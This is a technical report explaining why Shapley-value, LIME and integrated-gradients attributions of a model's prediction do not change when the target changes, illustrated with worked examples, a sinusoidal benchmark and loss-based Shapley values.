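# Why Shapley explanations of a prediction do not explain its deviation from the target

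## What does a Shapley explanation of a prediction explain?

Shapley values divide a total among the contributors who produced it together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of groups whose members gain by acting jointly. In machine learning, the total is a model's prediction for a single case, and the contributors are the model's input variables, called features. Each feature receives a score, positive if it raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko proposed this use in 2010, and it became common after Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published a version called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. Analysts often compute these scores after something has gone wrong. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) cites applications to sensor faults, unexpected crop yields and unusual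 warranty claims.

*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) describes a typical failure of a neural network trained to forecast the hourly energy use of a house in London, Ontario. The network used the previous 48 hours of ten features: past consumption, temperature, humidity, wind speed and six calendar variables such as the hour and the month. For one hour it predicted 1.60, but the true figure was 4.75 (the paper gives no unit). On the test data it was off by only 0.15 on average.

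The model f takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x), here 1.60. The target y is the observed outcome that the model had to predict, here 4.75. The deviation is the prediction minus the target, f(x) − y = 1.60 − 4.75 = −3.15.

Whoever manages the house might ask why the network predicted 1.60, or why it was wrong by 3.15. The first question can be answered before the hour begins, because the network and its inputs already determine the prediction. Answering the second requires knowing something about the hour itself. A heater may have jammed, the meter may have misread, or the network may never have learned how the household behaves in such conditions. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* that a large deviation can come from a badly trained model or from an unusual case, and that an outsider without the training data can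 hardly tell which. They also doubt that the popular methods help, because those methods explain the value of f(x), whereas the person with the problem wants to know why f(x) differs from y.

To see whether that doubt is justified, one has to look at what exactly a Shapley score divides.

### Players, coalitions and the formula

A cooperative game consists of players and a value function v. For each set of players S, called a coalition, v(S) is the amount that its members can achieve without the others. In a game that explains a prediction, the players are the features. A coalition is a set of features whose values are treated as known, and v(S) represents what the model would predict given only those values. The base value, v(∅), is the value when no features are known, and all the scores are measured from it.

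Shapley's way of sharing out the total is easiest to picture as a queue. Put the features in some order and reveal them one by one. Each time a feature joins, v changes, and the feature that has just joined gets credit for the change. If there are three features and they arrive in the order 2, 3, 1, then feature 2 receives v({2}) − v(∅), feature 3 receives v({2, 3}) − v({2}), and feature 1 receives v({1, 2, 3}) − v({2, 3}). A different order would generally give different credits, because what a feature adds can depend on what is already known. The Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. For n features the formula is

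φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is simply the share of the n! orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i.

The number of coalitions doubles with every added feature. With 13 features, Idé and colleagues needed about an hour on a laptop to score one case exactly. The Ontario network has 480 inputs (ten features at 48 time steps), too many to calculate the scores exactly, so the usual software estimates them from a sample of coalitions. Sampling makes the scores less precise, but they still estimate the quantity in the formula.

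Four properties together uniquely determine this rule. Their names vary a little, but *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) discusses versions of all four.

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to v(all features) − v(∅), with nothing left over.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that would add the same amount to every coalition receive the same score.
- **Linearity.** If a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of the scores it would get from the two separately. Doubling the value function doubles the scores.
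- **Null player.** A feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use the word "dummy" for such a feature.

No other rule has all four properties, and this uniqueness is the standard argument for preferring Shapley values to rival scores. Lundberg and Lee used a slightly different list, in which "local accuracy" replaces efficiency and "consistency" requires that a feature's score not fall when its contribution to every coalition stays the same or grows. They thought consistency made symmetry unnecessary. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample showing that uniqueness fails without symmetry. The fix is small and does not change the scores.

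Most of what follows relies on efficiency. In the order 2, 3, 1 above, the three credits add up to v({1, 2, 3}) − v(∅), because v({2}) and v({2, 3}) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus and so cancel. The same cancellation happens in every order, so the averaged scores have the same sum. The scores therefore divide the difference between v({1, 2, 3}) and v(∅), and the choice of v determines both values.

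### Three ways to leave a feature unknown

A trained model needs a value for every input feature, so computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside S. There are three common ways to do this.

The baseline method uses a single reference input x′, such as all zeros or the average case. Features in S keep their real values and the rest take the reference values, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). The base value is f(x′).

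The marginal method draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, usually a sample of past cases, and averages the resulting predictions: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. This is equivalent to averaging the baseline method over many reference inputs. The draw ignores the known features, so a January date can be paired with a July temperature.

The conditional method draws the unknown features only from cases that match the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If the known date is in January, the temperatures drawn are January temperatures. In *shapr*, a paper that presents a software package for conditional scores, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) note that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but proposed an estimation method that computes the marginal one. They add that most software still computes the marginal one because it is much simpler.

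The choice between the conditional and marginal methods can greatly change the explanation, as an example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows. In it, a model with two features squares the second and ignores the first. In nearly all cases the first feature equals 1 and the second is 1 or 2 with equal chance; very rarely, both equal 5. In that rare case the prediction is 25, against an average of about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide. Under the conditional method, learning either feature alone reveals that this is a rare case and raises the expected prediction to 25. The two features split the 22.5 evenly, so the feature that the model ignores gets 11.25. The marginal method gives that feature zero, as most people would want, but to do so it has to run the model on inputs such as (5, 1), which never occur.

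Both results are computed correctly. In the conditional game, the feature the model ignores is not a null player, because knowing its value changes v. The null-player property applies to the value function, and a user who takes it as a guarantee about the model will be misled. An auditor checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's sex, for instance, could find a sizeable score for sex even though the model doesn't use it. Jullum and colleagues object that marginal scores mislead when features depend strongly on one another, because they use the model's output in regions where it had no training data and where its output has little practical meaning. The conditional method also has a practical weakness, because it requires estimating all the conditional distributions. Sundararajan and Najmi observe that if these estimates come from matching cases in the training data, and no other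 case shares any exact value with the case being explained, every feature receives the same score whatever the model does.

Even within the marginal method, the scores depend on the reference cases. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger scored the inputs to the failed Ontario forecast twice, once with a random sample of past cases as the background and once with past cases chosen for their similarity to the failed hour. Calendar variables such as the month scored highest with the random background, while past consumption and the weather scored highest with the similar cases. The network, the input and the prediction of 1.60 were the same both times, but changing the background changed the starting point from which the scores explained the prediction's difference.

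### What the scores add up to

When all the features are known, there is nothing left to fill in, and all three methods give v(all features) = f(x). When none are known, the marginal and conditional methods both give the average prediction. Efficiency then fixes the total:

sum of the scores = f(x) − average prediction.

This report calls these scores, which are the usual SHAP scores, prediction-based Shapley values. The target y does not appear in the equation. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger state the same identity for the Ontario house as "prediction equals base value plus the sum of the scores", which includes 1.60 but not 4.75.

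Past targets affect the Shapley scores because the model learned from them, so a network trained on another house would have produced different scores. But the scores do not take into account the target of the case being explained, and the otherwise unremarkable forecast was a failure only because it missed that target.

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger use that number at a later stage. Because the network's prediction was too low, they label the features with negative scores "contributors" to the anomaly and those with positive scores "offsets". With the similar cases as background, humidity, temperature and wind speed are among the contributors. These features did pull the forecast down from its base value, and the forecast turned out too low, but that doesn't show that the weather had anything to do with the house drawing 4.75, or that the network was wrong to let the weather lower its forecast.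 The target determines which sign is labelled a contributor, but the size of each score comes from dividing f(x) minus the base value among the features.

The model can be pictured as a surface whose height above each input is the prediction. A prediction-based explanation compares the surface's height at x with its average height, whereas the deviation is the vertical distance between the surface at x and the observed point. *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) calls the change along the surface an "increment" and contrasts it with the deviation. The paper also proves that the scores from prediction-based explanations do not depend on the target. An increment can be large when the deviation is zero, as with an unusual input that the model predicts perfectly, and the reverse can also happen.

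*Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) gives a reason to think that a cleverer way of averaging over coalitions would not fix this. It separates three decisions: which quantity to study, which value function to use for it, and how to share the result among the features. The value function must equal the chosen quantity once all features are known. Shapley's properties concern only the sharing, and no way of sharing can make up for a badly chosen value function. The paper recommends choosing the quantity first, and it regards efficiency as the property that matters, because efficiency ties the scores to that quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into feature scores, takes a similar view and calls the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice".

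This greatly weakens the appeal to uniqueness. The Shapley value is unique for a given v, but many v are possible, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them. Much of the debate over marginal and conditional scores concerns two value functions with the same end point, f(x). Someone investigating a failed prediction first needs to know whether f(x) is the right end point. To divide the deviation among the features, they need a value function that includes y.

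### A running example

The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand on a small case. Let the outcome be

Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + noise,

where X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent of one another and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the model be f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂. This is the correct model and no other could do better on average, since nothing in the features helps to predict the noise. The average prediction is 0. As Sarpong and Commey note, marginal and conditional value functions agree when the features are independent, so one calculation covers both.

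In case A the input is x = (1, −1), and the prediction is f(x) = 2 × 1 + (−1) = 1. There are four coalitions:

| Known features | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | average of 2X₁ + X₂ | 0 |
| X₁ only | 2 × 1 + average of X₂ | 2 |
| X₂ only | 2 × average of X₁ + (−1) | −1 |
| both | 2 × 1 + (−1) | 1 |

If X₁ arrives before X₂, the value goes from 0 to 2 and then from 2 to 1, which credits X₁ with 2 and X₂ with −1. If X₂ arrives before X₁, the value goes from 0 to −1 and then from −1 to 1, which gives the same credits. The averages are therefore (2, −1), and they add up to 1, which is the prediction minus the average prediction. This is a good explanation of why the model predicted 1, since the value of X₁ raised the prediction by 2 from the average and the value of X₂ lowered it by 1.

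Small changes to the value function would change the explanation of the same prediction. With the baseline method and a reference input of (1, 1), the base value is 3 and the scores are (0, −2), because X₁ equals its reference value and X₂ is 2 below its own. If X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.5, the marginal scores would still be (2, −1). Under the conditional method, however, the expected value of X₂ given x₁ = 1 would be 0.5, which raises v for X₁ alone to 2.5. The expected value of X₁ given x₂ = −1 would be −0.5, which lowers v for X₂ alone to −2. The scores would then be (2.75, −1.75), which add up to 1, as required.

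None of these calculations called for a target.

In case B the input is x = (0, 0), and the prediction is 0, which is also the average prediction. Each feature is at its mean, so revealing it changes nothing. All four coalitions therefore have the value 0, and the SHAP scores are (0, 0). The target is y = 4, so the deviation is 0 − 4 = −4. It comes entirely from the noise, which took a value four standard deviations from its mean. Noise at least that far from its mean, in either direction, occurs about once in 16,000 cases. The scores are still correct, because they divide up the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is 0 here.

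## Why does the explanation stay the same when the target changes?

In case B the model missed by 4 and both features scored 0. The target had no influence on those scores because the value function was the prediction alone. The scores stay exactly the same, whatever the model, input or target, if an analyst who wants to know why f(x) differs from y gives the software f(x) − y instead of f(x). This holds even though the end point of the game is then the deviation itself and y appears in every step of the calculation.

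### The definition and the theorem

Idé and Abe gave this property a formal definition. Let Aᵢ(x, y) be the score that an attribution method A gives to feature i, for a case with input x and target y. The method is "deviation-agnostic" if

Aᵢ(x, y) = Aᵢ(x, y + Δ)

for every model f, every case (x, y), every shift Δ and every feature i. Moving the target by any amount, with the model and the input held fixed, then leaves every score where it was. A later paper that Idé wrote with other colleagues speaks of "deviation insensitivity", and the plainer word deviation-insensitive will do for both.

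A method that never receives the target trivially gives the same explanation when the target changes. For instance, the Z-score measures how many standard deviations a feature's value lies from that feature's mean, so y cannot affect it. The usual SHAP scores do not use y either. To test Shapley values more fairly, Idé and Abe define the deviation function F(x, y) = f(x) − y and compute the scores for F, holding the target at its observed value in every coalition.

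Their proof takes two lines. Write ⟨f | x_S⟩ for the average prediction under the marginal method when the features in S are known. Averaging over the unknown features does nothing to a fixed number, so

⟨F | x_S, y⟩ = ⟨f | x_S⟩ − y.

When feature i joins the coalition S, it earns the credit

⟨F | xᵢ, x_S, y⟩ − ⟨F | x_S, y⟩ = (⟨f | xᵢ, x_S⟩ − y) − (⟨f | x_S⟩ − y) = ⟨f | xᵢ, x_S⟩ − ⟨f | x_S⟩.

The two copies of y cancel, so each credit for F equals the corresponding credit for f. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these credits, so the Shapley values for F and f are also equal. Replacing y with y + Δ does not change them, because y + Δ cancels in the same way.

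The target cancels only if it stands in a term of its own that no feature can alter. The plain deviation, f(x) − y, meets that condition, while squared and absolute error do not. Idé and Abe's stated reason, that F is linear in y, is a little too loose. For example, dividing the deviation by σ(x), the model's typical error for inputs like x, gives (f(x) − y)/σ(x), which is still linear in y. But the target is now multiplied by 1/σ(x), so revealing a feature that affects σ changes the value by an amount that depends on y.

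### A shorter proof from the axioms

The same result follows from two properties of Shapley values, without any formula for the scores. With y fixed, the game for F is the sum of the game for f and a constant game, in which every coalition, including the empty one, has the value −y.

In the constant game, adding a feature never changes the value, because −y − (−y) = 0. Every feature is a null player and scores zero, so by linearity each feature has the same score for F as for f. The argument uses neither efficiency nor symmetry, so it also applies to other ways of assigning scores, such as the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally.

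Efficiency then shows where the target has gone:

sum of the scores = (f(x) − y) − (average prediction − y) = f(x) − average prediction.

Subtracting the target moves the end point and the base value by the same amount, and the scores divide only the distance between them. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) first subtract v(∅) from every coalition's value, so that the empty coalition is worth zero, as in classical game theory. This cancels any constant added to every coalition's value, such as −y, before the scores are computed. Kernel SHAP, a widely used sampling method, estimates the scores from the same normalised game, so changing the target does not change its estimates either, provided that both runs use the same samples.

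The table illustrates the cancellation for Case A, which has a prediction of 1 and scores of (2, −1). It gives the value of each coalition for f(x) − y at three targets.

| Target y | Nothing known (base value) | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both known (the deviation) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | (2, −1) |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −4 | (2, −1) |
| −3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | (2, −1) |

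The prediction is exactly right in the first row, 4 too low in the second, and 4 too high in the third. In every row, learning X₁ adds 2 and learning X₂ takes away 1.

The base value here is an odd quantity, the average deviation that would result if the target stayed at y while the input was drawn at random from the population. With a target of 5, the predictions for random inputs would be 5 too low on average. The prediction for the real input is only 4 too low, so its features brought the prediction 1 closer to the target. With a target of −3, the predictions for random inputs would be 3 too high on average and the real one is 4 too high, so the same features moved the prediction 1 further from the target. The scores are (2, −1) in both cases, so a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the features brought the prediction closer to the target or moved it further away.

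For the house in Ontario, too, subtracting the true consumption from the forecast would not change the scores for humidity, temperature and the other features.

### Attempts to get round the theorem

In the proofs the target is a fixed number, but the features' scores also stay the same if the target Y is a player alongside them. While Y is unknown, the marginal method fills it in from its overall distribution, which contributes the average target E[Y]. When Y becomes known, the value changes by −(y − E[Y]), whichever features are already in the coalition, so this change is Y's entire score.

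In case A with y = 5, the average target is 0, so X₁ scores 2, X₂ scores −1 and the target scores −5. These scores add up to the deviation of −4, but we learn from them only that the prediction was 1 above average and the target 5 above average, which we already knew from the prediction, the target and their averages. If the target is −3 instead, its score becomes 3, and the scores of X₁ and X₂ stay the same.

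Another idea is to change the base value, since it is the only part of the explanation that the target affects. Textbook games require v(∅) = 0. An analyst could meet this requirement by setting the empty coalition's value to zero and leaving the other values at f(x) − y, without the subtraction that Janzing and colleagues perform. In case A with y = 5, the four coalitions are then worth 0, −3, −6 and −4. If X₁ arrives first, the credits are −3 for X₁ and −1 for X₂. If X₂ arrives first, they are 2 for X₁ and −6 for X₂. The average credits are −0.5 for X₁ and −3.5 for X₂, which add up to −4 and depend on the target.

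These scores depend on the deviation only because the feature added first now receives the old base value, −5. Each feature comes first in equally many orders, so each receives −2.5 on top of its former score. In general, each of n features receives the same extra amount, (average prediction − y)/n. In case B, where the miss came entirely from noise, this method assigns −2 to each feature. Because the target shifts all the scores equally, it gives no reason to suspect one feature more than another.

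In classification, a third option is to explain the probability that the model gave to the true class. Suppose that the target y is 0 or 1 and the model returns p(x), its probability that y = 1. The function to explain then depends on the target: it is p(x) when y = 1 and 1 − p(x) when y = 0. But 1 − p(x) is a constant minus p(x), so by linearity its scores are those of p(x) with the signs reversed.

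Suppose the average predicted probability of class 1 is 0.3, the prediction for this case is 0.9, and two features account for the difference with scores of 0.5 and 0.1. If the true label is 1, the probability of the true class rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the scores stay the same. If the true label is 0, that probability falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and the scores become −0.5 and −0.1. The model is confidently right if the label is 1 and confidently wrong if it is 0, but the sizes and ranking of the features' scores are the same. Such scores don't meet the definition of deviation-insensitive, because they change with the label, but the analyst learns nothing from the change beyond the label itself.

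With three or more classes, each class has its own probability function, so a different true label can result in a different set of scores. Each set still explains one of the model's outputs, and an analyst could have computed all of them before learning the label.

### Which Shapley values the theorem covers

The 2023 papers contain a slip in terminology that could confuse a reader about the theorem's scope. Both say they use the "conditional expectation" version of the Shapley value, but when Idé and Abe write the averages out in full in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, they use the marginal method. Sundararajan and Najmi, whom they cite for the definition, call that method random baseline Shapley and reserve "conditional expectations" for the conditional method. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) also apply the conditional label to a plain average over the training cases in *Sequence-Aware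 Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*.

The marginal version is also called interventional, as in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025), which distinguishes it from the conditional and baseline versions. The term comes from causal reasoning. Janzing and colleagues point out that drawing the unknown inputs without regard to the known ones gives the effect of setting the known inputs by hand and leaving the others alone. They consider this the right way to drop a feature and regard attempts to make SHAP more faithfully conditional as a mistake.

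For the theorem, the mislabelling does no harm. A fixed number passes through a conditional average just as easily:

E[f(X) − y | X_S = x_S] = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − y.

In the version of case A with correlated features, the conditional scores are (2.75, −1.75) whether the target is 1, 5 or −3. The baseline method's scores don't change with the target either, because of the same subtraction. This holds for any way of filling in unknown features that doesn't use y.

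The proof breaks down when the filling-in uses y, that is, when v(S) contains E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, Y = y]. In case B, a target of 4 is evidence that the features were probably high. It raises the expected prediction from 0 to 10/3 before any feature is known, so the feature scores have to account for the difference between 10/3 and the actual prediction of 0. A different target would change that difference. The explanation also comes to depend on the target, less formally, when an analyst picks background cases because their outcomes resemble the one under investigation. The theorem therefore does not apply if a reader takes the papers' word "conditional" to mean conditioning on everything known about the case, including the target.

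### LIME and integrated gradients

Two other popular methods also give explanations that stay the same when the target changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near x with a linear formula. It draws perhaps 1,000 random inputs close to x, runs the model on each, and fits β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ to the outputs. The coefficients β₁ to βₙ are the scores, and a penalty on their absolute sizes pushes the less useful ones to zero.

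To explain the deviation, one fits the formula to f(x) − y instead. For each random input x⁽ᵏ⁾ the squared error of the fit is

(f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − y − β₀ − β₁x₁⁽ᵏ⁾ − … − βₙxₙ⁽ᵏ⁾)².

The target and the intercept β₀ appear here only through their sum, and the penalty does not apply to β₀. If the target rises by Δ, lowering the intercept by Δ leaves every error unchanged, so the same coefficients remain best. In the running example, LIME without the penalty returns the coefficients (2, 1) for every input and every target, and the intercept is −y.

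Idé and Abe add that the best coefficients are unique because the fitting problem is convex. Convexity alone does not guarantee uniqueness, since a convex function can reach its minimum at more than one point. The theorem holds even without uniqueness, because shifting the intercept pairs each solution for one target with a solution for the other that has the same coefficients.

LIME's intercept thus plays the same role as the base value in Shapley explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this by comparing how SHAP and LIME scores change when an age variable is reduced to a limited number of values. The change in the score for age correlated with the change in the model's output at between 0.42 and 0.76 for SHAP, but only about 0.10 for LIME. One explanation the paper considers is that LIME's intercept can absorb a change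 in the output's level, while Shapley scores have to absorb any change in f(x) minus the average prediction. The evidence is weak because LIME's scores also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's from sampling alone, which could hide a real response. SHAP's stronger response does not contradict the theorem, because the experiment changed the prediction for the case, whereas a new target shifts the deviation and its average together.

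Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, works with slopes. It starts at a reference input x′ and moves in a straight line to x. Along the way it averages the slope of f in the direction of feature i, then multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). They don't depend on the target because y does not vary with xᵢ, so f(x) − y has the same slope with respect to xᵢ as f(x). Idé and Abe also let the target vary along the path, from a reference value y′ to y, and the feature scores stay the same. The target's own score would be −(y − y′), much as it was when the target was treated as a player.

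The reference input x′ is arbitrary, and different choices can give very different scores. Expected integrated gradients removes this choice by averaging over reference inputs from the whole population. Idé and Abe credit its first definition to *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020), but that paper analyses an existing method, Expected Gradients, by Erion and colleagues. Because the individual scores do not depend on y, their average does not either. The averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, as Shapley values do.

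The resemblance goes further than the total. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe expand both methods as power series around x, in the distances Δᵢ = xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and find that the first two terms are identical:

score of feature i ≈ ⟨Δᵢ⟩ ∂f/∂xᵢ − ½ Σₖ ⟨ΔᵢΔₖ⟩ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xₖ,

where the angle brackets denote averages over the reference inputs and k runs over all the features. The factor of ½ on the terms that join two different features arises in two ways. For Shapley values, such a term counts only if feature k is still unknown when feature i arrives, which is true in half of all orders. For integrated gradients, the factor comes from averaging along the path between x′ and x.

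For a model with only linear terms, squares and pairwise products, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree exactly. With higher-order terms, they can differ. Take f = x₁²x₂, a reference input of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 1). The output stays at 0 unless both features change, so the Shapley values split the total of 1 equally, with ½ for each feature. Integrated gradients gives ⅔ to x₁ and ⅓ to x₂.

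The slip over "conditional" matters here because the derivation depends on marginal averages. In the correlated version of case A, expected integrated gradients gives (2, −1), the same as the marginal Shapley values. The conditional Shapley values are different, so the equivalence fails for them even with a linear model.

Idé and Abe also connect LIME to the group. As the reference input approaches x, the derivative of integrated gradients approaches the local slope of f, which LIME estimates when its penalty is negligible. They conclude that all these methods belong to one "integrated gradient family" and are insensitive to the target. An equivalence that holds only to second order could not by itself establish that the methods share this insensitivity, but the direct proofs do. Each method uses only differences or slopes of the model's output between inputs, and adding a constant to the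 output changes neither.

### The sinusoidal benchmark

To make the property visible, Idé and Abe designed a test model simple enough for exact scores:

f(x) = 2 cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂).

At the input x = (½, 0), the first cosine is zero, so the prediction is 0. This is 1 too low for a target of 1, 1 too high for a target of −1, and exactly right for a target of 0. The existing methods, applied to f(x) − y, give the following scores, which are the same for all three targets.

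| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | 0 |
| LIME | −2π | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | −⅔ | 8/3 |

The Shapley values are computed for inputs spread evenly over a square that covers whole periods of the cosines. Each cosine then averages to zero, so the expected prediction is still 0 when only one feature is known. Each feature therefore always gets half of f(x), which is 0 here. LIME measures the slope, which is steep in the direction of x₁ and flat in the direction of x₂. Integrated gradients divides the change in output between a reference input and x among the features. The output is 0 at x, 2 at the reference input (0, 0) and −2 at the reference input (0, 1). Moving the reference input shifts most of the credit from x₁ to x₂.

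Idé and Abe argue that an ideal method would give x₁ a strong score for the first two targets and no score for the third, where nothing went wrong. None of the four rows does this. LIME and the first version of integrated gradients single out x₁, but they do so just as strongly when the prediction is perfect. The Shapley values are right for the third target only because they are always zero. Scores from Idé and Abe's own method, generative perturbation analysis, do change with the target. Their ideal is open to dispute because it assumes that x₁ caused the deviations, and noise in the target could have produced the same three points. The existing scores stay constant whether or not that assumption is correct.

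Idé and Abe also ran a version with sampled data, as one would have in practice. They drew ten sets of 100 random inputs and recomputed the scores with each. The Shapley values varied considerably from one set to the next, yet they were the same for the targets 1 and −1. An analyst who reruns an explanation on a new background sample and sees the scores move should therefore not take the movement for a response to the error. (Anyone repeating the experiment should use the formula with two cosines. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* prints a sine in place of the second one, which would make the model's output zero along the whole line x₂ = 0.)

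### How the finding came about

The effect appeared in experiments before anyone published a proof. In February 2021, Idé and colleagues, then at IBM Research, presented likelihood compensation, their method for explaining deviations, at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. For comparison, they extended LIME and Shapley values to f(x) − y in their slides, where they gave the aim of the LIME extension as "to be able to explain deviations". The accompanying paper calls the extended versions LIME+ and SV+.

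The extension did not make the explanations depend on the target. Idé and colleagues tested it on the "Mexican hat", a function with a round central peak and a shallow trough around it. They gave the input (1, 0) two targets, 0.2, which is above the prediction, and 0, which is below it. LIME+ and SV+ each produced the same scores for both targets. They also tested LIME+ on a month of energy data from an office building in India, where its scores mostly reflected the ordinary weekly pattern, even on the days with the largest anomalies. They could not include SV+ in this comparison because they had no training data from which to fill in unknown features.

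According to the closing slide, both methods are insensitive to deviations in practice, and theory can justify this. The paper likewise says that both methods can be proved "invariant to the translation in f", but it does not give the proof. In the Boston house-price data, however, the signs of the SV+ scores seemed unpredictable to the team, who suspected complicated correlations among the features. The theorem suggests a simpler explanation. The sign of a Shapley score depends on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction relative to the average, so there is no reason to expect it to match the direction of the deviation.

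Idé and Abe published the proofs in their two 2023 papers. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* was first submitted to a journal on 8 May 2021, three months after the conference, according to a footnote in the paper. In a later talk, *Computing Input Responsibility Scores in Black-Box Anomaly Detection*, Idé called the theorems "strong impossibility results" and stressed that the limitation remains when one explains f(x) − y.

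The theorem rules out two value functions, f(x) and f(x) − y, along with any others in which the target appears separately from the features. Shapley's rule can be applied to any value function, so "impossibility" is too strong a word if it refers to Shapley values in general. Miyaguchi and colleagues worded the limitation more carefully in a 2025 study of defective semiconductor wafers, writing that Shapley values show deviation insensitivity "when the prediction function itself is used as the value function".

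## Does explaining the error instead of the prediction solve the problem?

The theorem no longer applies if an analyst squares the deviation. In (f(x) − y)², the target multiplies the prediction, so the target no longer cancels when a feature joins a coalition. Squared error is a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Loss-based Shapley values use a loss as the value function and divide it among the features. Researchers already treat this as a separate use of Shapley values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) lists work on explaining a model's loss separately from work on explaining its predictions.

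Loss-based scores usually change when the target changes, which is an improvement. But for squared error, each feature's score always changes by a multiple of its ordinary SHAP score. A feature with an ordinary score of zero therefore keeps the same loss-based score however wrong the prediction was. In case B, both features have an ordinary score of zero, even though the model missed by 4.

### Two value functions for one loss

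Unknown features have to be averaged out, and the averaging can come before or after the loss. One option is to average the predictions and then compute the loss of that average:

v(S) = ℓ(E[f(x_S, X_rest)], y),

where ℓ is the loss. This is the loss of the expected prediction. The other option is to compute a loss for every filled-in input and average the losses:

v(S) = E[ℓ(f(x_S, X_rest), y)].

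The expected loss is the average loss over the filled-in predictions. Once all the features are known, the expected loss and the loss of the expected prediction both equal the actual loss, ℓ(f(x), y). Before that they generally differ, and for squared error the expected loss is larger by the variance of the filled-in predictions. In case B with no features known, the expected prediction is 0 and its squared error is 4² = 16. The filled-in predictions have a variance of 5, so the expected loss is 16 + 5 = 21.

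With either value function, the base value depends on the target. The SHAP documentation page *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* notes that the base value becomes a function of the label instead of a single number, and that users have to supply the labels. Its example uses a classifier trained on census data and explains the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The base value for people with label 1 differs from the one for people with label 0. For the first ten people, the scores plus the matching base value reproduce the log losses to within a millionth. The largest of these losses is 1.76, which means that the model gave the true class a probability of only 17%.

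Because the base value changes with the target, the scores add up to the difference between the loss of the actual prediction and the loss without any information about the features, both measured on the same outcome. An outcome that nobody could have foreseen makes both losses large, and the scores don't account for the part common to both.

A feature's score is positive if adding the feature raised the loss, on average over the orders in which features can be added, and negative if it lowered the loss. Some methods measure performance instead of loss, which reverses the signs.

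### How much the target matters

The derivation for squared error is new here, but it needs only linearity. Start with the expected loss and multiply out the square:

E[(f − y)²] = E[f²] − 2y E[f] + y²,

where each average is over the unknown features. The last term is the same for every coalition and drops out, just as −y did in the theorem. The score of feature i is therefore

φᵢ[f²] − 2y φᵢ[f].

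Here φᵢ[f] is the ordinary SHAP score, and φᵢ[f²] is the score that feature i would receive if the model returned the square of its prediction. The loss of the expected prediction gives the same formula, except that the first term comes from squaring each coalition's expected prediction. In both versions, the first term depends on the model and the input but not on the target.

If the target rises by Δ, each feature's loss-based score changes by −2Δ times its ordinary score. An analyst who has the ordinary scores and the loss-based scores for one target can therefore calculate the loss-based scores for any other target without running the model again.

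For case A, where the prediction is 1 and the ordinary scores are (2, −1), the loss of the expected prediction gives these results:

| Target y | Nothing known (base value) | X₁ only | X₂ only | Both known (squared error) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | (−2, 1) |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 36 | 16 | (−18, 9) |
| −3 | 9 | 25 | 4 | 16 | (14, −7) |

Unlike the ordinary scores, Shapley scores for the squared error show whether the features together moved the prediction towards the target or away from it. When the prediction is 4 too low (y = 5), the features reduced the squared error from 25 to 16. When it is 4 too high (y = −3), they raised the squared error from 9 to 16.

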